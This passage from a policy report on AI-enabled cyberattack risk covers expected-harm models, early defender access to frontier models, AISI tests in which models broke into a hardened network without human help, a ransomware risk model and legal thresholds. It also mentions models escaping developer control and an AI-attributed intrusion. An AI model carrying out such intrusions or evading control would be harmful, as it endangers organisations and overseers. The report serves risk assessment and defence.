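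Each of these measures reduces a different term in the earlier formula for expected harm. Avoidance reduces the number of attempts, defence reduces the chance that an attempt succeeds, and remedy reduces the harm per success. Suppose there are 20 attempts a year, 10% succeed, and each success costs $100 million, for an expected loss of $200 million a year. If each measure reduces its term by 30%, the expected loss falls to about $69 million. An uplift test on an unchanged test network would give the same result before and after these reductions.

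The paper offers these measures as illustrations and makes no claim about how well they work. Finding out requires a repeated cycle in which people identify and assess a risk, compare possible responses, carry out the best ones and measure the effect. Bernardi and colleagues call a society resilient if it has a strong capacity to do this.

Tests of dangerous capabilities belong to the first step, since they give early information about what attackers may soon be able to do. The later steps can take much longer. Governments took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood the harm. Action on AI could also stall if few people know about a risk, institutions lack money or skills, or countries do not coordinate.

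### The time before a capability spreads

Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who also co-wrote the 2018 report, argued in *Nonproliferation Is the Wrong Approach to AI Misuse* (2025) that timing should guide these preparations. A new capability usually appears first in a few expensive models and spreads as it gets cheaper to reproduce. Toner calls the time before it spreads widely an "adaptation buffer". She thinks governments and companies should use this time to prepare, because preventing the spread indefinitely would require increasingly intrusive controls.

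On this view, a capability threshold can be used to warn the rest of society that the buffer has started, as well as to decide when a developer should add safeguards. Restrictions on the model still help, because a company that delays a release or protects its weights gives defenders more time.

The buffer for cyber capabilities seems to be short. AISI found in 2026 that two leading open models performed about as well as closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, down from a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. AISI cautioned that this result does not predict whether open models will catch up as quickly with more recent jumps, such as Claude Mythos Preview's. According to CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders*, most assessments suggest that China either already has models with similar cyber capabilities or will develop them in slightly less than a year.

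### What defenders did with early access

Anthropic put something close to Toner's idea into practice in April 2026, when it gave Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software but kept it from the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported in May that the company and these partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in Firefox 148 with an older Claude model. In June, Anthropic extended access to about 150 more organisations (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026).

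The company also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, many of them maintained by volunteers. Figures from late May show where the work slowed.

| Stage | Flaws of high or critical severity |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own estimate | 6,202 |
| Checked, mostly by outside security firms | 1,752 |
| Real, at any level of severity | 1,587 |
| Real, and of high or critical severity | 1,094 |
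| Reported to maintainers | 530 |
| Fixed | 75 |

The 530 include 175 flaws that went straight to maintainers who had asked to receive them unchecked, so the stages do not follow one another exactly. Still, maintainers had fixed only 14% of the serious flaws reported to them. Anthropic expected many more fixes soon, since the industry convention gives developers 90 days before anyone publishes a flaw. It had also probably missed some fixes that came without an announcement. But it said the maintainers were overloaded, and some had asked it to slow down.

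Serious flaws took two weeks to fix on average. That average presumably leaves out flaws not yet fixed, so the true average may be much higher. Companies working on their own code were faster. Business customers used another model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch over 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

In terms of the simple model above, AI improved the search much faster than it improved the repairs. The 90-day convention also looks slow compared with a buffer of 4 to 7 months. A developer who took the full 90 days would use up three quarters of a four-month buffer before customers could install a fix.

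Other defenders have benefited. AISI spent two weeks using frontier models to look for set-up mistakes in its own research platform, and fixed one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. OpenAI used its delay of Astra much as Anthropic did. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that the company offered vetted defenders a less restricted version of GPT-5.6 Sol within days of announcing the delay.

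It is harder to tell whether all this has reduced attacks. In September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates, while nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in cyberattacks. We would expect this if defenders were using the buffer well, but also if attackers had not yet caught up.

David Chismon of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) was pessimistic, arguing that attackers can use AI more freely than defenders can. In a report covered by CyberScoop, three security specialists similarly argued that attackers can adopt AI without the caution and bureaucracy of a multi-billion-dollar business, and that the limits of patching put a heavier burden on defenders.

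By late November, the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*. The attackers exploited only old weaknesses, using hacking frameworks with cheap, capable open models or illegally resold access to other models.

That last detail suggests a limit to early access, which lets software makers find unknown flaws before criminals do. A hospital like the one in the earlier example, with an unpatched server and a login that needed only a password, gains little from a better patch until somebody installs it.

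### A hardened network with nobody watching

Some organisations do install their patches and follow good practice. AISI built a test network of this kind, called Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. It took five months to design, build and secure, and the NCSC reviewed the design. AISI had planted a weak path for models to find in its earlier networks, but not in this one. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reported that both models broke in without human help in every completed run.

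Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the details:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |
| GPT-6 Astra | All 11 that finished | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | All 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The models formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, behavior AISI had not seen in its test networks before. Progress had been quick. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an attack on a small, weakly defended AISI network, but succeeded in only 3 of 10 attempts, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test*.

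AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the results do not show what a criminal could do with the public version. They are more relevant to what someone could do with stolen weights. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) adds that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start.

The missing security team matters most for adaptation. Defenders can make a network hard to enter, and they can detect intruders and respond, but Zero Energy tested only the first. A model that tries hundreds of things over 15 hours might set off alarms long before it succeeds. AISI did not penalise models for triggering alerts in its earlier test networks, so a noisy attack could score as well as a quiet one.

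The result is still bad news for organisations that rely on good configuration alone. GPT-5.6 Sol never got in, even though its safeguards were also off, so the absence of a security team doesn't by itself explain the newer models' success. The NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*, in which the agency's Peter Haigh wrote that progress in frontier AI "changes the risk calculus for all organisations".

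An exercise with human attackers gives some idea of what a security team adds. CISA's specialists attacked two real organisations, a government services body and a water company, at the same time and with the same methods. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) reports that staff at one organisation caught the first malicious program and disconnected the affected machines within 2 to 20 minutes. At the other, nobody responded, and the attackers read the security team's email to check whether anyone had noticed.

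The attackers nevertheless took over both networks and reached the systems each organisation considered most sensitive. Two cases are too few to show how often quick detection works, and a model may be better or worse than people at staying hidden. But we can't assume that a security team would have stopped Astra, or that most organisations have one as alert as the better of these two.

Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 39% of the "Hard" challenges and none of the "Elite" ones in tests on real software and hardware. AISI could learn more by repeating its test with defenders who also use AI and counting how often they catch the model before it reaches its goal.

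### What Google DeepMind assumes about adaptation

Threshold frameworks take some account of how defenders and society adapt, although a threshold mainly describes a model rather than its targets. OpenAI's criteria already include whether any feasible measure could remedy a harm, and Google DeepMind relies on adaptation when it decides how securely to protect a model's weights.

The company argues against stricter security for cyberattack models, and it makes a similar argument about harmful manipulation. It expects the harm from manipulation to come more slowly and thinks society has workable defences against large-scale misuse.

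Google DeepMind recommends a higher level of security for a model that has greatly accelerated AI research, partly because its theft could weaken society's ability to adapt to powerful AI.

The recommended security for cyberattacks and manipulation is Security Level 2+, the same as for weapons. But the recommendation for cyberattacks and manipulation, unlike the one for weapons, rests largely on the assumption that defenders and society will adapt. If that assumption is wrong, the recommended level may be too low for those two risks.

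The framework cites no evidence for the assumption. The 2026 evidence on cybersecurity partly supports it. Defenders with a strong model can find thousands of flaws in weeks, and if somebody stole a model's weights, the developer could offer defenders the same model. But a thief might keep the theft secret, and then defenders wouldn't know they had to hurry. Even defenders who did know had fixed only a small share of the open-source flaws by late May.

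Defences against manipulation are less certain to work. For elections, Bernardi and colleagues suggest tools that detect AI-generated material, records of where an image came from, and campaigns to teach people about fake content. In extreme cases a country could rerun the vote, as Germany and Malawi have done. These defences exist, but that doesn't show they would work against a very persuasive model. Public warnings can also backfire, because a politician can more easily dismiss genuine evidence as fake when people distrust everything they see.

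Google DeepMind could find out later that it was wrong. It reviews its framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate. It may also update its assessment of a released model after an incident. The review can draw on research, test results and information from other companies, so it could include evidence about defences. But the framework doesn't require staff to check whether defences have improved as expected.

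Such a check need not be difficult for cybersecurity. Staff could track how long developers take to fix serious flaws, how many users install the fixes within a month, and how soon attackers exploit a flaw after it becomes public. If attackers got faster while repairs did not, the company would have grounds to recommend stronger security. Manipulation has no equally obvious measure, so relying on adaptation there is harder to justify. In 2019, the Dawes Centre's workshop had already rated how hard each crime would be to defeat, but a single rating goes out of date.

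### Patches and vaccines

Software patches can spread unusually fast once written, because automatic updates can deliver them to hundreds of millions of devices within days, at almost no cost per copy. Delays still happen, mostly because people don't install the patches. In May 2017 the WannaCry ransomware disrupted hospitals across England by exploiting a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier. Owners of power stations, factories and medical devices patch even more slowly, because they can't easily switch the equipment off for an update.

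A vaccine takes longer even when everyone wants it. In January 2020, researchers published the genetic sequence of the virus that causes COVID-19, and Moderna designed its vaccine within days. Companies then had to test their vaccines on tens of thousands of volunteers and build up production. Britain began vaccinating the public that December. This was extraordinarily fast, but many people in poorer countries waited much longer.

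Unlike a vaccine, a good mask works against many airborne diseases, so a government can buy masks before anybody knows which disease is coming. But factories have to make them, whoever stores them has to replace them as they age, and people have to wear them properly. Many hospitals ran short in spring 2020 because they had not stored enough.

A buffer of 4 to 7 months would therefore leave time for many rounds of software patches but would run out before a vaccine like those for COVID-19 reached the public. That estimate comes from cyber tests, and the buffer may be different in biology. Even a year would leave little time for testing, production and delivery, and nobody could start designing a vaccine against a new engineered virus until they had seen it.

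Preparation for biological attacks therefore has to begin before a model reaches the dangerous level and rely more on measures that work against many diseases. Preventing attacks also becomes more valuable. For example, companies that sell synthetic DNA can check orders for dangerous sequences whether or not the customer used AI. While such protections remain incomplete, developers have a stronger case for restricting models in biology than in cybersecurity, where restrictions also slow the people who write patches.

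## Risk models that combine attackers, targets and uplift

An analyst has to put attackers, targets and uplift into one calculation to compare faster patching with stricter safeguards on a model. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) attempted this for nine kinds of cyberattack in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*. They estimated the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success, first without AI and then with it. Murray works at SaferAI, which studies AI risk, and the co-authors include security specialists from RAND, Cisco and several universities.

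### Choosing nine scenarios

The researchers started with lists much like those in the older taxonomies. They classified actors by RAND's five grades of hacking operation, from amateur attempts (OC1) to the top-priority operations of the most capable states (OC5). They took targets from American and British lists of critical sectors and sorted them into four groups: organisations with money or data worth stealing, targets of espionage, infrastructure such as power and water, and transport and emergency services. They began with seven types of attack vector, such as phishing and malware, that Google had used to sort real cases of attempted AI misuse. But phishing is usually only one step in an attack, so they worked with security experts to describe whole attacks.

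They did not treat motive as a separate dimension because they thought it followed from the actor and the vector. This is true of ransomware gangs, who want money, but less true of data theft, which could serve a blackmailer or a spy.

Five levels of actor, four groups of targets and seven types of attack alone would give 140 combinations. The researchers favoured attacks that had been common in the past and removed near-duplicates and unrealistic combinations, such as hobbyists attacking critical infrastructure. They kept only scenarios in which they expected AI to make a noticeable difference. Within each of two pairs of scenarios, they varied mainly the size of the target, to test whether AI helps attackers go after larger victims.

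In seven of the nine scenarios, the estimated risk was higher with the best AI of October 2025 than without AI. This doesn't show how common uplift is among cyberattacks in general, because the researchers had picked scenarios where they expected AI to increase the risk.

### A ransomware attack in nine steps

One scenario resembles the attack on the hospital, but with more skilled criminals. Gangs of about ten people attack companies with 75 to 250 employees. They break in through a flaw in software exposed to the internet, steal data, encrypt the company's files and demand a ransom. The baseline assumes the gangs have no AI, or none good enough to help.

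Murray and colleagues estimated the number of gangs in stages. They assumed that about 700 groups and individuals rent ransomware from its makers, and that about 200 of these are gangs with the right level of skill. They assumed that 40% of these gangs attack companies of this size, that 40% of those both steal and encrypt data, and that 29% of those that do both break in through a software flaw. That leaves about 9 gangs, which they rounded to 10.

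They had three estimates of how often each gang attacks: 150 attempts a year based on the staff time an attack needs, 350 based on past successes, and 400 based on the regular income a gang would need to stay motivated. They chose 200, giving the most weight to the estimate based on staff time.

To estimate the chance that an attack would succeed, they used MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts what hackers do into 14 tactics. They generally kept a tactic only if failing at it would ruin the attack. They assumed that two preparatory steps always succeed, which left nine steps that could fail. For each, they estimated the chance of success if the previous step had succeeded, then multiplied the nine figures to get 6.4%.

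A successful attack costs the victim about $815,000. Recovery accounts for $650,000 of this. The other $165,000 is the average ransom, since about 30% of victims pay and those who do pay about $550,000. The expected damage is therefore:

10 gangs × 200 attempts × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million a year

The researchers checked this against known ransom payments. If every other ransomware criminal earned as much as the members of these gangs, payments worldwide would total about $600 million a year, compared with a published estimate of $813 million for 2024. The total therefore seems to be about the right size, but the individual factors could still be wrong, because an estimate of attempts that is too high could cancel out a success rate that is too low.

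### From benchmark scores to damage

To link what a model can do to each factor in the calculation, the researchers then used two public benchmarks. Cybench is a set of 40 hacking puzzles, and BountyBench uses 40 real flaws that companies had paid people to find. The researchers ranked the tasks by difficulty and asked experts, in effect, how likely a gang would be to get through each step if its AI could solve a given task and all the easier ones.

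The researchers approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. For each question, the experts gave a best guess, a lowest and a highest plausible value, and how confident they were that the true value lay between those two. They discussed their answers in a workshop and then revised them. The ransomware scenario required 50 such estimates from each expert. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five invented security experts, and one human expert checked the answers for implausible ones.

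They also ran the simulated experts on the ransomware scenario to compare them with the human experts. The table gives the simulated experts' most likely values. The bottom row multiplies the rows above it.

| Step | Without AI | Best AI of October 2025 | AI that solves every benchmark task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting into the network | 60% | 66% | 77% |
| Running malicious code | 50% | 61% | 60% |
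| Gaining administrator rights | 70% | 76% | 82% |
| Spreading to other machines | 65% | 70% | 71% |
| Encrypting the files | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| The other four steps together, held fixed | 59% | 59% | 59% |
| All nine steps | 6.4% | 10% | 13% |

Small improvements at five steps roughly double the chance of success. The simulated experts also expected more attacks, an increase that an uplift trial would not measure. Their estimate of the most likely number of gangs rose from 10 to 12 and then 18, and their estimate of attempts per gang rose from 200 to 215 and then 250.

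These figures are less precise than they look. The researchers drew values at random from the simulated experts' ranges 100,000 times and calculated the damage each time. With the AI of October 2025, 90% of the results fell between $8.8 million and $1.75 billion a year, so the top of the range is about 200 times the bottom. With AI that solves every task, the range was $30 million to $2.9 billion. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), explains that such ranges reflect how unsure experts are of the true value, rather than how much it varies by chance. The baseline of $102 million falls inside both ranges, so they are too wide to determine from them how much AI adds.

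The human experts expected AI to increase the damage far more than the simulated experts did, by over ten times as much in some comparisons. The two groups' estimates of the chances of success differed by less than 6% on average, but the simulated experts' estimates of quantities such as the number of gangs and the damage per attack were up to 70% lower. The human experts also disagreed most with each other about these quantities. This may be partly because a number of attackers, unlike a probability, has no upper limit. But the disagreement also suggests that experts know least about the parts of the risk that uplift trials leave out.

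Both the human and the simulated experts gave some odd answers. One human expert estimated that a factor would be a third of its baseline value, apparently without noticing the baseline. The simulated experts sometimes rated a stronger AI as less useful than a weaker one, even though the stronger one could do everything the weaker one could.

In two of the nine scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies, the estimated risk fell when attackers used the AI available in October 2025. The simulated experts argued that such tools could slow down or mislead skilled attackers. But they gave narrower ranges than the baseline, which lowered the average, so the fall may be weak evidence about real attackers. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers.

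### Limits on risk and limits on capability

A company with a reliable estimate of the damage a model could do must still decide how much damage is too much before releasing it. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, call this limit a risk threshold, meaning the likelihood and severity of harm that a company or regulator will accept. In American aviation, for example, the chance of a failure that prevents a plane from flying on and landing safely should not exceed 1 in a billion per flight hour. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per year of a plant's operation, and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

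A capability threshold serves as a proxy for a risk threshold, because a company can test a model's capabilities more reliably than it can estimate the resulting harm. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies first define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds.

In the ransomware scenario, suppose a regulator would accept an extra $20 million of expected damage a year. With 10 gangs making 200 attempts each, every percentage point added to the chance of success adds $16 million in expected annual damage, so the chance could rise by 1.25 points, from 6.4% to about 7.7%, without exceeding that limit. If AI helped only with getting into the network, the success rate for that step could rise from 60% to about 72%. The company would set its capability threshold at the benchmark tasks that experts associate with a 72%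 success rate.

If the number of gangs then doubled, each percentage point would cost $32 million. The company would have to lower the threshold to stay within the same limit, even though no model had changed. A capability threshold that a company never revises can therefore become too lax.

Koessler and colleagues think a stated risk threshold makes it harder for a company to rationalize whatever risk its newest model poses. They think it also helps the company spend its safety budget consistently and avoid committing to a particular safeguard too early. But applying a threshold depends on accurate risk estimates, and somebody has to decide how much harm a model's benefits can justify. A company also has a reason to produce low estimates. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) raises the same concern, and adds that companies may underestimate risks unintentionally. Koessler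 and colleagues therefore want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them, and consider regulators the most legitimate people to set the thresholds.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes another approach, outcome-based thresholds, citing Meta's framework. The developer first names an outcome it considers intolerable, then writes scenarios in which someone uses a model to cause it, and tests whether the model could "uniquely enable" one of them. The scenarios can stay the same as models change, which makes the tests easier to repeat.

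The word "uniquely" could exclude a lot of harm, though. The ransomware gangs already succeed in 6.4% of attempts without AI. A model that doubled their success rate would not uniquely enable the attack, but it would add about $102 million a year in expected damage. This approach works better for harms that hardly anyone can cause today than for common crimes that AI makes more frequent.

### What the law asks for

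The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can choose to follow as a way of complying with the AI Act. The chapter's list of possible sources of risk includes most of what company thresholds leave out. Besides a model's capabilities and tendencies, it covers the "offence-defence balance, including the potential number, capacity, and motivation of malicious actors", the number of users, how easily somebody could remove the safeguards, and how vulnerable the affected environment is.

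A company that signs the code agrees to write scenarios, model how the harm could occur, and estimate its probability and severity. The estimates can be ratings such as "moderate" instead of numbers. The company then decides whether the risk is acceptable, normally by using tiers that it must define in terms of capabilities. It may also add risk estimates to the tiers. A company can therefore consider attackers' motives when it identifies a risk but leave them out when it decides about release.

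The code requires signatories to assess four risks: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It also gives examples of other risks to consider, including sexual images made without consent, which OpenAI's criteria seem to leave out. But a risk counts as systemic under the code only if it is specific to the most advanced capabilities, so a company could leave these images out by arguing that ordinary image generators already make them.

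*California SB 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk more narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The model must have given expert-level help with a CBRN weapon, escaped the control of its developer or user, or carried out a cyberattack, or what would be a serious crime if a person did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

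The condition about oversight excludes much of what people usually mean by misuse. The four criminals in the hospital case directed the model themselves, so their attack would not count even if it had cost $1 billion. The spies who used Claude in 2025 approved the main steps of their attacks, so those attacks probably wouldn't count either. The ransomware gangs' attacks are also too small to count, because each costs about $0.8 million and the law doesn't add separate incidents together.

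The law also excludes information that the public can get in a similar form from a source "other than a foundation model", meaning a general-purpose AI model. In effect, the baseline is what people could find without AI. A company can excuse dangerous instructions by showing that a textbook contains similar ones, but not by showing that a rival's chatbot gives them. Large developers must also publish how they define and assess thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but the law lets them choose the thresholds. The definition of catastrophic risk doesn't mention the number or motives of potential attackers, though a company would still need to consider both to judge whether a risk is "foreseeable and material".

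### Are rough numbers better than none?

Murray and colleagues argue that a company that never measures risk can't know how much its safeguards reduce it, or whether they are sufficient. They also argue that published numbers let experts find exactly where they disagree. For example, they assumed that 40% of the gangs both steal and encrypt data, after finding sources that reported data theft in 83% to 96% of ransomware cases, though not always together with encryption. If the true share were 80%, the expected damage would double to $204 million. Readers can't easily correct a threshold that refers to "meaningful" assistance in this way, because nobody has written down the assumptions behind it.

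One objection is that a rough number may mislead people more than an admission of ignorance. A minister who hears "$102 million" may never hear about the range. The Frontier Model Forum points out that aviation regulators can use records of past failures and well-understood causes, while AI developers have little history to use and may face new kinds of failure. Murray and colleagues respond that aviation and nuclear power took decades to develop their methods. That is a good reason to start now, but it doesn't justify trusting the first results. Attacks are also harder to count than engine faults because attackers hide their failures and change their methods.

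Parts of the ransomware model are weak. The researchers had no suitable benchmark for ransom negotiations, so they used Cybench, partly because its cryptography puzzles might indicate how well a gang could encrypt files. They assumed that attackers have full access to the AI without safeguards, and they left out new defences, reasoning that attackers probably adopt AI faster than defenders. The model can therefore describe the security of an average company today, but it doesn't yet estimate how much it would help to patch faster as attackers improve.

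Estimates based on past attacks can also miss a change in how attackers work. The figure of 150 attempts a year came from the number of days a gang's members would need for each attack. A year later, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into AISI's unmonitored test network without human help. If gangs had such a model without its safeguards, staff time might no longer do much to limit how many attacks they attempt.

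Entirely new attacks are harder still to include. Murray and colleagues give the example of unskilled hackers attacking a uranium processing plant. If nobody attempts this today, the baseline is zero, and multiplying it by any uplift still gives zero. An attack that nobody has imagined won't appear among the scenarios. The break-in at Hugging Face wouldn't appear either, because the list of actors contains only people. Adding more scenarios would help a little, but each one needs dozens of estimates, and the present nine don't add up to the total risk from cyberattacks.

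A company that sets a capability threshold without numbers still relies on experts' guesses about attackers and harm, so leaving out the figures doesn't make the threshold safer. The danger of false precision is a good reason to publish the ranges and assumptions alongside the estimate. It is also a good reason not to let one number decide a release automatically, since a company could choose a convenient figure from a range as wide as $8.8 million to $1.75 billion.

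Comparisons within a scenario are more reliable than its estimate of total damage. If a safeguard halves the gangs' chance of getting into a network, the expected damage also halves, whether there are 1 or 40 gangs. A defender can therefore use the model to decide which step to block first without relying on the $102 million estimate. The main risk is that the gangs will switch to a way in that this scenario doesn't cover, such as stolen passwords.
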